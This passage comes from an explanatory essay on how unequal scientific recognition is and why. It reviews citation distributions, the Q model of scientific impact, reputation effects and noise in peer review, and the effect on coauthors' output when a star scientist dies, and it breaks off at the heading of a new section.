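In *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (2021), Nielsen and Andersen ranked authors by citations instead. Their data covered 26 million articles by 4 million authors in 118 natural and medical disciplines, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Research literature increasingly dominated by a few 'elite researchers'*. The most cited 1% of authors received 14% of citations in 2000 and 21% in 2015.

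The rise need not mean that the gap in quality between leading scientists' work and other scientists' work has grown. In Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite*, one of the two authors suggests that huge teams, collaboration between disciplines and better computing could all have contributed, but says that establishing this would take more research. Nielsen and Andersen also calculated the shares with fractional credit, which corrects for the length of author lists. But a leading scientist who joins more teams will still gain share, as in the example of the ten scientists.

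| Data | Authors | Top group | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotka, chemistry, 1907–1916 | 6,891 | The 1% with most entries | 17% of entries |
| Ioannidis and colleagues, all fields, 1996–2011 | 15.2 million | The 1% who published every year | 20% of authorships, 31% of citations |
| Nielsen and Andersen, natural and medical sciences, 2000–2015 | 4 million | The 1% with most citations | 21% of citations |

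If the distributions were lognormal, top 1% shares of 17% and 21% would correspond to a σ of about 1.4 and 1.5. (The 1% with the most papers would have a larger share than the 20% in the middle row, because Ioannidis and colleagues chose people for how continuously they published.) By these measures, science is unequal, but far less so than the most extreme fields in Daniel and Todd's review, where the top 1% had over 80% of the total.

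An individual's citation record also depends on the database. Mingers and Leydesdorff describe a study of three British business schools whose most prolific researcher had 109 publications. Google Scholar contained 92% of them, and the more selective Web of Science contained 40%. The average number of citations per paper was 31.5 in Google Scholar and 12.3 in Web of Science. Coverage is good in the natural sciences and much worse in fields where people write books and reports, so comparing researchers who publish in different formats can be very misleading.

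### The dispute over the shape of the tail

In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) used data on 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes and concluded that individual performance follows a power law, not the bell-shaped normal curve that personnel research had long assumed. For researchers, they counted the articles that each of 490,185 authors had published in the top five journals in each of 54 academic fields between January 2000 and June 2009, giving every co-author full credit. The power law fitted better than the normal curve in all 54 fields. The chi-square statistic, which is higher when the fit is worse, averaged 23,888 for the power law and 44 trillion for the normal curve.

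The second figure is less impressive than it looks. For each range, chi-square squares the gap between the actual and predicted number of people and divides by the predicted number. If the normal curve predicts a trillionth of a person with 20 papers, and one such person exists, that person alone adds about a trillion to the total. Also, no symmetrical curve could have fitted the sample, because everybody in it had at least one paper and most people in data of this kind have only one or two. A lognormal would also have fitted much better than the normal, but O'Boyle and Aguinis compared only the power law and the normal.

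Other researchers replied that the choice of people and measures can create a heavy tail. In 2014, Beck, Beatty and Sackett studied untenured industrial psychologists in research-oriented departments. Joo and colleagues report that a normal distribution could describe these psychologists' publication counts. Such departments tend to dismiss people who publish too little, which narrows the range. A manager comparing applicants at the same career stage may therefore see much smaller differences than someone looking at every author in a database.

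In a later analysis that reused much of the same data, Joo and colleagues, including Aguinis, largely withdrew the claim about power laws. They compared seven distributions and found that a pure power law best described only five of the 229 samples, or 2%. Among the 54 research fields, a "power law with cutoff", which starts like a power law and then falls faster at high values, fit best in 34. The lognormal fit best in nine, the pure power law in three and the exponential in one, and the comparison was inconclusive in the other seven.

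Most of those classifications as a power law with cutoff came from a tie-break rule. On fit alone, 41 of the 54 fields were undecided, nine were lognormal, three were power laws with cutoff and one was a pure power law. When several distributions fitted about equally well, Joo and colleagues chose the one that can take fewer shapes. They classed the lognormal as flexible and the power law with cutoff as inflexible, so they rejected the lognormal whenever the two tied. In agriculture, for example, both survived the statistical tests, and they chose the power law with cutoff.

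They defend the tie-break rule with a simulation. Their full procedure identified the true distribution 91% of the time, against 58% without the rule. But a rule that favours certain shapes will do well when those shapes are common in the simulated data, and nobody knows how common they are in real careers. The lognormal came out ahead in nine of the 13 research fields where the data were decisive.

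Ties of this sort are common. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman examined 24 quantities from many areas of science that people had claimed followed power laws. According to a summary by one of them, quoted in Language Log's *One law to rule them all?*, they could reject the power law in seven cases and could rule out the lognormal in only one. Only word frequency had good evidence for a power law.

The lognormal is not a safe default either. Delabays and Tyloo fitted curves to the number of papers per author in 14 journals, including *Nature*, *The Lancet* and *Annals of Mathematics*. They tested each fitted curve by generating 5,000 artificial data sets from it and checking whether the real data lay unusually far from the curve. This test rejected the pure power law for all 14 journals. A power law with cutoff passed for three journals, and the distribution from Price's model of cumulative advantage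 passed for two. Nothing they tested fitted the other nine, and they discarded the lognormal early because it was far from matching. Part of the disagreement may arise because they counted papers in single journals rather than over whole careers. For citations, Thelwall (2016) writes in *Are the discretised lognormal and hooked power law distributions plausible for citation data?* that there is no agreement on which distribution fits best.

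The parties agree that the tails of publication counts are usually heavier than a bell curve's and lighter than a pure power law's, as they were in Lotka's own table. A funder who extrapolates a power law from ordinary researchers will therefore overestimate how many people produce 10 or 50 times the typical output.

### The Ortega hypothesis

In *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930), the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of mediocre people. Sociologists later used the name "Ortega hypothesis" for the idea that leading discoveries depend on many minor contributions. If the hypothesis is true, a count that gives most of the credit to a few authors leaves out much of what made their work possible.

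Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the idea in 1972 by examining which papers physicists cite. If minor work supports major work, important papers should cite many papers by obscure physicists. The Coles found that physicists, even the less distinguished ones, mostly cited a small and eminent group. They suggested that science might progress just as fast with fewer scientists. In 2010, Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff ran a much larger test across several broad areas of science. They found that highly cited papers drew more heavily on earlier highly cited papers than ordinary papers did, which also counts against Ortega.

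Both tests are valid only if reference lists record what a paper depended on. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts read a small set of papers on the history of genetics for signs of earlier work that had influenced them, and found that the references covered only about 30% of those influences. Authors also tend to cite the famous source for an idea when several would do, which would produce the pattern the Coles observed even if obscure work was useful. Authors may cite a paper because they used it, because they disagree with it or out of habit, so even a complete list would not show how valuable each contribution was.

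Suppose that 50 laboratories each measure the properties of one material, and an eminent chemist collects the results into a single table. Over the next decade, 1,000 papers cite the table, while each original measurement is cited only once, by the chemist. Judged by citations, the chemist did nearly everything, even though the table could not exist without the laboratories' work.

The Coles' suggestion could still be right in this case. If any one laboratory had closed, the table would have been one row shorter, and another laboratory might have filled the gap. The minor contributors are indispensable as a group, as Ortega thought, but each is easy to replace. The chemist may be easy to replace too, if a colleague was planning the same table, but citation counts don't show whether there was such a colleague.

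## Career records and experiments on skill, luck and reputation

A scientist who writes a famous paper may be unusually able or may have been lucky once. Records of the same people's work over decades help distinguish the two. Experiments can go further by holding the work constant and changing only the audience, the judges or the name on the title page.

### The Q model

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, reconstructed the careers of 2,887 physicists who published in the *Physical Review* journals. Each had a career of at least 20 years, at least ten papers, and at least one paper every five years. Sinatra and colleagues measured a paper's impact by the number of citations it received in the ten years after publication.

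Most of these physicists published their most cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers because that was when they published the most. Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's own papers, and the timing of the most cited paper across the whole group stayed the same. The early peak is therefore not evidence that creativity fades with age. In a career of 50 papers, the 3rd was as likely to be the most cited as the 47th. This "random-impact rule" also held in six other disciplines. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

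The rule is compatible with a pure lottery, in which every paper by every physicist has the same chance of success and the only advantage comes from writing more papers. Sinatra and colleagues tested that model and rejected it because it mispredicted how citations of a physicist's best paper rise with the number of papers they write, and couldn't reproduce the link between those citations and the average for their other papers.

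They replaced it with a model in which a paper's impact is

Q × p

Here p is a luck term, drawn anew for each paper from a distribution shared by all scientists, and Q is a personal factor that stays constant through a career. Both are lognormally distributed. Sinatra and colleagues interpret p as the potential of the project a scientist happens to choose, and Q as the scientist's ability to realize that potential.

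To estimate Q, one averages the natural logarithms of the citations to each of a scientist's papers, subtracts the average logarithm of p (0.92 for these physicists), and exponentiates the result. If the logarithms average 1.85, which corresponds to about six citations, Q is e^0.93, or 2.5. A single success has little effect on the estimate. For someone with 50 papers, raising one of them from 10 citations to 1,000 increases Q by about 10%.

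The logarithm of p has a variance of 0.93 and the logarithm of Q a variance of 0.21. On a logarithmic scale, Q therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation in the impact of single papers, and luck for the rest. Because luck averages out over many papers and Q does not, the same figures imply that Q accounts for about half of the variation in physicists' average results over five papers, and 82% over 20.

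Q varies only modestly by the standards of heavy-tailed distributions. If all these physicists had written the same number of papers, the 1% with the highest Q could have expected about 3% of the citations, a share typical of thin-tailed jobs. The number of papers varies more than Q does, and physicists with a high Q also tend to write somewhat more. Allowing for both raises the expected share of the top 1% to about 7%. Differences are presumably wider among everyone who starts out in physics, since the sample leaves out people who quit early or published only a few papers.

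Early papers predicted later ones fairly well. For 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q separately from the first and second halves of the career. In 95% of cases, the two estimates differed by no more than they would if the papers had come in random order. They then used each physicist's first 20 papers to predict their h-index after 40 papers. (A scientist has an h-index of 15 if 15 of their papers have at least 15 citations each.) The true value was within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71% of physicists, but it would have been for about 95% if the model's margins of error were right. The test was also fairly easy, because half of the 40 papers had already been published when the forecast was made.

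Q identified Nobel laureates more accurately than total citations, the h-index or the most cited paper did, and the number of papers was the least accurate measure. Recruiters would have trouble using Q, though, because the method counts each paper's citations over ten years. An estimate from someone's first 20 papers isn't complete until ten years after the twentieth.

### What Q may absorb

Q measures whatever stays constant in how other scientists receive a person's papers, which could be skill or something else. In Northeastern University's *New study*, Sinatra says that Q is "not a measure of the quality of a scientist" and may reflect where the scientist studied and worked, and even gender. The model's equations would be the same whether Q reflected skill or these other factors. Sinatra and colleagues found that removing any single collaborator from a scientist's record made little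 difference to Q, but they could not say what produces it.

If a physicist spends 30 years at a famous university, cumulative advantage would raise their Q just as skill would, and the effect would look just as stable.

*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) questions whether the data require a talent factor. It starts from an older model in which scientists pick a few papers at random, cite them, and copy some of their references. It argues that an upgraded version of this process could also produce scientists with many highly cited papers. The objection has some force because Sinatra and colleagues ruled out only luck that affects each paper independently of the author's other papers. Luck that carries over from one paper to the next could be mistaken for a personal factor.

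Q may also be less constant than the model assumes. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) points out that the Q model describes differences between people and was not designed to capture how impact changes within a career. If Q does change, someone assessed during a good stretch would look better than their long-run average. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) fitted the model to careers outside science with consistent results, which suggests that it applies widely. This doesn't favour skill over reputation as the explanation, because reputation matters in the arts too.

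### Mathematical Olympiad scores

Measuring ability before a career begins avoids some of these problems, because the person has no scientific reputation yet. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives teams of high-school students six difficult problems each year, each worth up to seven points. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000 and recorded their doctorates, publications and citations in mathematics up to 2015.

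The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. Among participants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. A difference of one standard deviation therefore corresponds to about a third more publications and 60% more citations. These differences are large for a group that national competitions had already selected from the best students in each country. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones.

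Part of the gap comes from career choice. Only 22% of participants earned a doctorate in mathematics, and those who went into finance or medicine count as producing almost nothing. A student who loves mathematics may both train harder for the Olympiad and stay in the field afterwards. Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean teenagers' capacity to solve problems, whether innate or gained through practice.

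They also compared Olympiad medallists who earned PhDs in mathematics with other mathematics PhDs. The 145 gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as graduates of the top ten doctoral programmes. This ratio is based on very few winners, about nine of the 4,710 participants. The medal's age limit of 40 also favours mathematicians who start early.

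Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, repeated the comparison with 126 science prizes and all five of the oldest science Olympiads. About one in 56 gold medallists in mathematics went on to win a major prize, against about one in 150 silver medallists and one in 862 undergraduates from Caltech, the most successful of ten leading universities. Participants in the biology Olympiad had won none. The signal is strong for mathematics, but 55 of every 56 gold medallists had not won a major prize, and 95% of prizewinners had never taken part in any of the five Olympiads. (Many of the older winners were at school when the competitions were small or did not exist.)

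Among students with equal scores, Agarwal and Gaule found that those from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer publications and receive 56% fewer citations than those from high-income countries. This is their most useful result for separating ability from circumstances. By the figures above, the citation gap is about as large as the gap associated with 13 points in the competition. Agarwal and Gaule allow for other explanations, such as students in poorer countries training harder for the exam or caring less about mathematics for its own sake. But worse universities and a shortage of money are likely causes too, and if so, circumstances affect output about as much as a large difference in measured talent.

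### Narrow wins and narrow losses

Grant competitions come close to giving recognition at random near the funding line, because applicants just above and just below it are nearly identical. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compares young scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health between 1990 and 2005 for its standard research grant, worth an average of $1.3 million over five years. Of these, 561 scored just above the line and 623 just below it. The two groups had been indistinguishable on ten characteristics, including past publications and citations.

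Among those who stayed in the agency's grant system, the narrow losers and narrow winners published about the same number of papers over the next ten years, but the losers' papers did better. In the first five years, 16.1% of the losers' papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, against 13.3% of the winners' papers. The theory of cumulative advantage, which holds that early success leads to more success, predicts that the narrow winners would pull ahead.

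The narrow losers were also more likely to leave, and a year after the decision the share still active was about 11 percentage points lower than among the winners. If the weakest scientists left, the average of those remaining would rise without anyone improving. This probably explains some of the gap, but it is hard to explain all of it this way. If 12% of the winners had also left, and they had written a normal number of papers but no highly cited ones, the winners' rate of highly cited papers would have risen from 13.3% to only about 15.1%. Wang and colleagues ran a harsher version of this test, removing the winners who had the most papers and the fewest hits, and the losers still had the higher rate. They concluded that failure had made some people better scientists.

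A much larger replication, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025), casts doubt on that conclusion. It examined 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Narrow losers again had an advantage, but it depended on the funder and the statistical model, and it didn't extend to applicants further from the funding line. Traag and colleagues suggest that rejected applicants are especially likely to reapply if their work is highly cited, so a study of only those who reapply over-represents the strongest rejected applicants.

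People who won an early grant were more likely to win later ones, and this held across funders and statistical models. The study covered more than 100,000 applications, and Science|Business reported that 26% of people who won early-career funding won again later, compared with 15% of those who were turned down. That gap partly reflects real differences in quality, but the advantage also appeared among applicants close to the funding cutoff.

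So a nearly arbitrary decision changes who gets money later, and in the American data it also changed who stayed. There is little sign that it improved the winners' research. But the American study was a weak test of how money affects research, because over the first five years the narrow losers who stayed received only $0.27 million less per person from the agency than the winners, far less than the value of one grant.

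### Separate audiences, different hits

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested whether the same pop songs would become popular if history were rerun, a test nobody can run on the fame of physicists. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors, mostly teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them from one to five stars, and download any they liked.

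The website randomly assigned visitors to two groups. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs, and its downloads served as a measure of each song's quality. The other group also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. This second group was split at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. The songs and the kinds of listener were the same in every world, so any large difference between worlds had to come from early choices influencing later ones.

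In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than they were among visitors who chose independently. Different songs became hits in different worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but nearly any other result was possible.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, visitors who could see the download counts also saw the songs ranked by popularity. This stronger signal made downloads more unequal and less predictable, and it made success rise more steeply with quality. Rosen's superstar effect attributes such a steep rise to everyone preferring a slightly better product, but in this experiment at least part of the rise came from people following one another.

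*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers reversed the true popularity ranking so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Over time, the false popularity became real for most songs, though not for the market as a whole.

Scientists differ from teenagers choosing free music because a chemist who finds that a popular method fails has a reason to stop using it, whereas nobody can be proved wrong for liking a song. But Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have critics and advertising, and science has similar influences in its prizes, rankings and famous journals. Music Lab shows that small accidents can produce large and lasting differences in popularity, but not how much of the inequality in science comes from such accidents.

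### One manuscript, two authors

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) directly tested how reputation affects expert judgement. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, a junior researcher at the same institute who had 42 citations. (Both also co-wrote *Nobel and novice*.) The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the finance paper. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw none. The paper had not appeared online, so reviewers couldn't look up who wrote it.

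Among those who answered the invitation, 38.5% accepted when it named Smith, the famous author, compared with 28.5% when it named Inoua. To keep the name from affecting who took part, the main comparison uses 313 reports from reviewers who received an anonymous invitation and saw a name, if any, only on the manuscript.

When the paper carried Inoua's name, 65% of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 48% when it carried no name and 23% when it carried Smith's. About a fifth of reviewers who saw Smith's name recommended outright acceptance, which was rare otherwise. They also rated the same text higher for the novelty of its information and for how well the data supported the conclusions. At these rates, an editor who rejected a paper only when two independent reviewers both recommended rejection would reject it 43% of the time under Inoua's name and 5% of the time under Smith's.

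A reviewer who can't check every detail might reasonably treat an author's record as evidence. But if earlier reviewers did the same, the author's name has already improved that record, and each new reviewer counts the advantage again. The effect was also measured on a single paper, which anonymous reviewers found borderline, and with about as wide a gap in fame as exists in economics. The name would matter less for a clearly excellent or hopeless paper, and most pairs of job applicants are much closer in reputation.

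### Two committees for the same papers

Reviewers still disagree when the authors' names are hidden. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 trial and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

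Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the trial in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). Reviewers didn't know who had written the papers or that a second committee was reading them. Both committees accepted 99 of the 882 papers, only one accepted 203, and neither accepted the other 580, including 118 whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. If the committees had accepted papers at random at the same rates, they would have agreed on only about 46 acceptances, so their decisions contained real information about the papers. The decisions were also very noisy, because a paper that one committee accepted had only a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first rejected.

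The noise was worst at the top. The table shows what would have happened in 2021 if the conference had been more or less selective.

| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Share of accepted papers that the other committee would reject | Same share if decisions were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or special mention | 3.1% | 89% | 97% |
| All except borderline acceptances | 16.0% | 63% | 84% |
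| The actual decisions | 22.7% | 51% | 77% |
| Borderline rejections as well | 34.4% | 43% | 66% |

One committee chose 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, with three papers in common. These choices depend partly on whether a topic will interest a broad audience, not only on quality. But when Beygelzimer and colleagues selected papers by reviewers' scores alone, a stricter cutoff again made the selection less consistent.

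Cortes and Lawrence traced the disagreement to individual reviewers. They split each score into a part shared by everyone reviewing the paper, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. After they removed harshness, the other two parts were about equal. Adding reviewers would help, but each extra one would help less. Authors don't have a much clearer view of their own papers' quality. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues report, people who had written several papers together disagreed on which was better about a third of the time.

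Two committees could agree and still both be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 scores with citations seven years later. The scores had no significant correlation with citations among the 414 accepted papers, and a weak but significant one (0.22) among 680 rejected papers that they found elsewhere. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and this narrow range makes any correlation harder to detect. Even so, the reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at picking out the most influential ones.

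A single acceptance decision is therefore poor evidence about a researcher, but the evidence improves as decisions accumulate. Suppose one researcher's papers each have a 35% chance of acceptance and another's 20%. After three submissions each, the weaker researcher will have at least as many acceptances as the stronger one about half the time. After 30 each, this will happen only about one time in eight. Cortes and Lawrence warn against judging researchers by their number of papers at top conferences, particularly early in a career, when there are few decisions to average.

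### Rough limits and lasting luck

In both the career records and the experiments, quality sets rough limits on recognition, but recognition is partly arbitrary within those limits. Good songs seldom fail completely, weak papers seldom impress two committees, and physicists with a high Q tend to keep it.

In the Q model, luck is independent for each paper, so a long record reveals a researcher's ability. In the grant studies and the author-name experiment, however, one success makes the next more likely, so a long record may also reflect early luck.

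Sinatra and colleagues have evidence against a strong version of this second view. If a hit made readers keener on everything its author wrote afterwards, papers published after a physicist's most-cited one should have more citations than those published before it. They found no discernible difference. But they counted citations for ten years after each paper's publication, so a paper published two years before the hit could gain citations from its author's new fame for eight of those years. The comparison would therefore miss some of the effect, along with any advantage that began before the first paper, such as a doctorate from a famous university.

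Suppose that two equally able physicists apply for a post at a leading laboratory, and the committee chooses between them almost at random. If the post brings the winner 60% more citations per paper for the next 30 years, the winner's Q will be about one standard deviation higher than the loser's, and equally high in both halves of the career. A funder who studied both records would correctly expect the winner's papers to keep getting more citations, but would wrongly conclude that the winner was the better scientist and that the other physicist would have done worse in the same post.

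The evidence also conflicts on how finely anyone can rank people near the top. Olympiad scores separate gold medallists from silver medallists, and the two groups differ in the prizes they later win, but the NeurIPS committees agreed on their favourite papers only slightly more often than they would have by chance. This is probably because Olympiad graders can check answers against known solutions, while reviewers of new research have to guess which ideas will matter.

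## What happens when a star scientist dies

A field should recover quickly from losing a leading scientist whose record came mainly from cumulative advantage, but not from losing one with rare abilities that colleagues rely on. Several economists have studied whether fields do recover quickly by tracking the colleagues and research topics of scientists who died.

### Why deaths are informative

A scientist who works with a star and publishes a lot may have learned from the star, or may have been good enough for the star to want as a colleague. In *Superstar Extinction*, a study of American medical researchers by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), 28% of eminent scientists' coauthors were eminent themselves, and these coauthors would probably have done well without working with a star.

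A sudden death can help show whether a scientist was contributing to a collaborator's output. Other endings are usually less informative, because two scientists may stop working together when one of them runs out of ideas or becomes a dean, which could itself affect their output. A fatal car crash is unrelated to the survivor's work, so if the survivor's output then drops, the dead colleague was probably contributing something to it.

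Output also changes with age and with the growth of a field, so researchers compare scientists who lose a star with similar scientists who don't. Suppose both groups publish ten papers a year before the death. Afterward, the bereaved group publishes 11 a year and the comparison group 12. The bereaved scientists are publishing more than before, but about 8% less than if they had kept pace with the comparison group. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. It is valid only if the two groups' output would have changed in the same way without the death, and researchers can check whether it did so in the years before.

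Sudden deaths are better for this purpose than deaths after a long illness. A scientist who knows they are dying may work less for years and prepare a successor, and colleagues can begin to adjust before the death.

### What coauthors lose

Azoulay and colleagues began with 10,349 elite life scientists, about 5% of the relevant American workforce. Each met at least one of seven criteria: very high research funding, very high citations, many patents, membership of the National Academy of Sciences, a MERIT award from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), an investigator post at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, or an early-career prize. The group included promising younger scientists as well as established ones.

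Of these, 248 died between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger, while still active in research. Azoulay and colleagues looked up the causes of death in obituaries and dropped 136 people whose deaths their own colleagues could have expected. The remaining 112 died at an average age of 57 and had published about 140 papers each.

These 112 stars had 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools, or about 47 each. Azoulay and colleagues matched 5,064 of these coauthors with controls, each a coauthor of a star who was still alive. The coauthor and control in each pair had been in research for about the same length of time, had published at a similar rate up to the year of the death, and had a similar history of working with their star.

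After the death, coauthors' output fell by 8.2% relative to the controls. This figure weights each paper by its journal's impact factor, a crude adjustment for quality. Some of the fall was the loss of papers written with the star, but output of papers written without the star also fell, by 5.3%.

The standard errors imply a fall of roughly 4% to 13% for all papers and 1% to 10% for papers without the star, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Azoulay and colleagues had reported a larger fall, of 8% to 18%, in a December 2007 draft that used 137 stars.

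The gap widened over time, became statistically clear three or four years after the death, and showed no sign of closing. Grief would presumably have had its worst effects at the start. A slow decline makes more sense if coauthors were still using the star's last ideas, or were still funded by grants that typically ran for three to five years. As a check, Azoulay and colleagues assigned made-up dates of death to the controls' stars and found no effect.

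After a star dies, a coauthor who would have written 50 papers writes about 47, a modest drop of 6%. Across 50 coauthors, that drop equals the entire output of three average coauthors. The average star had published only about 1.6 times as many papers as the average coauthor, so the coauthors' combined loss may exceed the loss of the star's own output. This comparison is rough because it gives every author full credit for joint papers.

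The loss was surprisingly broad, given that most of these relationships were slight. The average pair had written just under three papers together, the last more than nine years before the death. Coauthors with only one or two joint papers still lost about 7% of their output, and Azoulay and colleagues couldn't reliably distinguish this from the loss among closer collaborators. Abandoned joint projects can therefore explain only part of the effect.

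### Close in ideas, not in place

Azoulay and colleagues measured how close a star and a coauthor were intellectually by comparing the subject keywords on papers they had written separately. Their coefficients imply that the quarter of coauthors with the most overlap lost about 17% of their output, while the rest lost about 6%. The paper's text gives 12.2% for the closest quarter, which is near the difference between the two groups' losses. The result is only just statistically significant, and when they divided the coauthors into four groups by overlap, they could not rule out that all four had lost the same amount.

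About 12% of the coauthors worked at the same institution as the star when the star died, and their output fell no more than that of the other coauthors. This doesn't prove that working near a star has no benefit, since a university may respond to a death by hiring someone else or giving the survivors more support, which would hide the loss of daily conversations.

Some contact with the star does seem to matter. On life-science papers, the junior scientist who did most of the work usually comes first and the head of the laboratory last. Coauthors who had only appeared alongside the star in the middle of the list, and so may barely have known them, had no net loss.

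A star's death could also have hurt coauthors because they lost a well-connected patron. If so, the losses should have been larger when the star had sat on an NIH grant panel, linked many otherwise separate scientists, or trained the coauthor. Azoulay and colleagues found no significant difference in any of these cases. However, only five of the 112 stars had recently sat on a panel, and they couldn't test whether stars had helped their friends with journal editors.

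Coauthors of the most cited stars lost about 11% of their output, compared with 3% for coauthors of the others. The star's funding made little difference. The gap between 11% and 3% is also statistically weak, but it fits the keyword result. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas that nobody else replaced.

### Stars who help and stars who don't

Citations and prizes reward scientists for their own output, but a scientist can be productive without being much help to others. In *Reconceptualizing Stars*, Oettl (2012) measured helpfulness separately from output by counting how often immunologists were thanked in the acknowledgments of more than 50,000 articles published in *The Journal of Immunology* from 1950 to 2007.

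Oettl classed scientists as highly productive if they had ever been in the top 5% for both citations and impact-weighted papers in a year, and as highly helpful if they had ever been in the top 20% for acknowledgments. Three acknowledgments were enough to qualify as highly helpful in 1995. The two qualities were weakly related, with correlations of about 0.2 that year. Oettl then followed the coauthors of 149 immunologists who had died and the coauthors of similar immunologists who had not.

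| Type of scientist | Deaths | Average papers | Average citations | Coauthors' later output, compared with the effect of a nonstar's death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All-star": productive and helpful | 35 | 83 | 4,905 | 16% lower |
| "Lone wolf": productive, not especially helpful | 17 | 59 | 2,107 | No significant difference |
| "Maven": helpful, not especially productive | 28 | 28 | 977 | 14% lower |
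| "Nonstar": neither | 69 | 23 | 495 | (baseline) |

All-stars had more than twice as many citations as lone wolves, so their greater effect on colleagues could partly reflect better research. But mavens had fewer than half as many citations as lone wolves, and their coauthors lost almost as much as the all-stars' coauthors did. A hiring committee that looked only at publication lists would have preferred the lone wolves to the mavens.

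When Oettl grouped all-stars and lone wolves together, as earlier studies had done, coauthors' output fell by 12% after a star's death. This is close to the 8% that Azoulay and colleagues found using different scientists and a different definition of a star, and is the nearest thing to a replication of their main result. If Oettl's classification is right, Azoulay's average combines stars whose deaths greatly reduced their coauthors' output with others whose deaths hardly affected it.

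The loss to coauthors also depended on the kind of help the scientist had given. It was largest for scientists whom others had thanked for advice, discussion and criticism, smaller for those who had supplied cells, antibodies and other materials, and not significant for those who had given technical assistance. Oettl's explanation is that a laboratory can find another supplier of antibodies more easily than another good critic. Relative to the effect of a nonstar's death, the quality of coauthors' papers fell but their number did not.

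These results come from small groups, particularly the 17 lone wolves. Oettl's standard errors allow for repeated observations of the same pair of scientists, but not for what coauthors of the same dead scientist had in common, so the estimates probably look too precise. Not all the deaths were sudden. Authors also sometimes thank powerful people because of their power, so Oettl's measure of helpfulness may partly reflect status.

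### Losing an ordinary collaborator

Azoulay and colleagues compared scientists who had lost a star with controls who had lost no one, so some of the 5 to 8% fall might have followed the death of any colleague. A funder choosing between a star and a good ordinary researcher needs to know how much the effects of losing each one differ.

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied the deaths of ordinary inventors. They linked American patents to tax records and identified 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger between 1996 and 2012. They matched each one with a living inventor who had the same year of birth and number of patent applications, then compared the dead inventors' co-inventors with those of their matches.

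Jaravel and colleagues studied 14,150 people who had shared a patent with an inventor who later died. Eight years after the death, these co-inventors were earning about 4% less than they otherwise would have, or around $7,000 a year. Their patents, weighted by citations, were down by 15%. Most of the inventors who died were not stars, and the average effect remained when the researchers excluded those who were.

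Their explanation is that inventors gradually learn how to work well with a particular partner, and that this knowledge is useless with anyone else. The evidence supports this. The fall was larger for survivors who had shared a larger proportion of their patents with the dead partner, or had worked with them for longer. Inventors who had worked at the same firm as the dead person without sharing a patent saw no fall, and neither did the co-inventors of co-inventors. The fall was also much smaller among patents that the survivor had produced without the dead partner.

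On average, the surviving inventors had shared more than half of their patents with the person who died, whereas the medical researchers had written about three of their 88 papers with the star. The inventors lost mostly joint work, while the star scientists' coauthors also lost papers that the star would never have appeared on. The inventors' 15% fall therefore doesn't show that an ordinary inventor matters more than a star biologist.

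The losses were much greater when the dead inventor had been in the top 2% for citations. Survivors in the lowest quarter for earnings lost about $6,600 a year if their partner had been in the highest quarter, and about $2,700 if their partner had been in the lowest. Both estimates have wide margins of error. Survivors who had earned more than their dead partner had no statistically clear loss.

Qualities other than eminence could also make a partner hard to replace. *Knowledge Transmission Across Ages* (2024), another study of inventors who lose collaborators, suggests that younger ones may be valuable because their knowledge is more recent. People may also invest more in a relationship with a young colleague because they expect it to last longer.

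### What happens to the star's field

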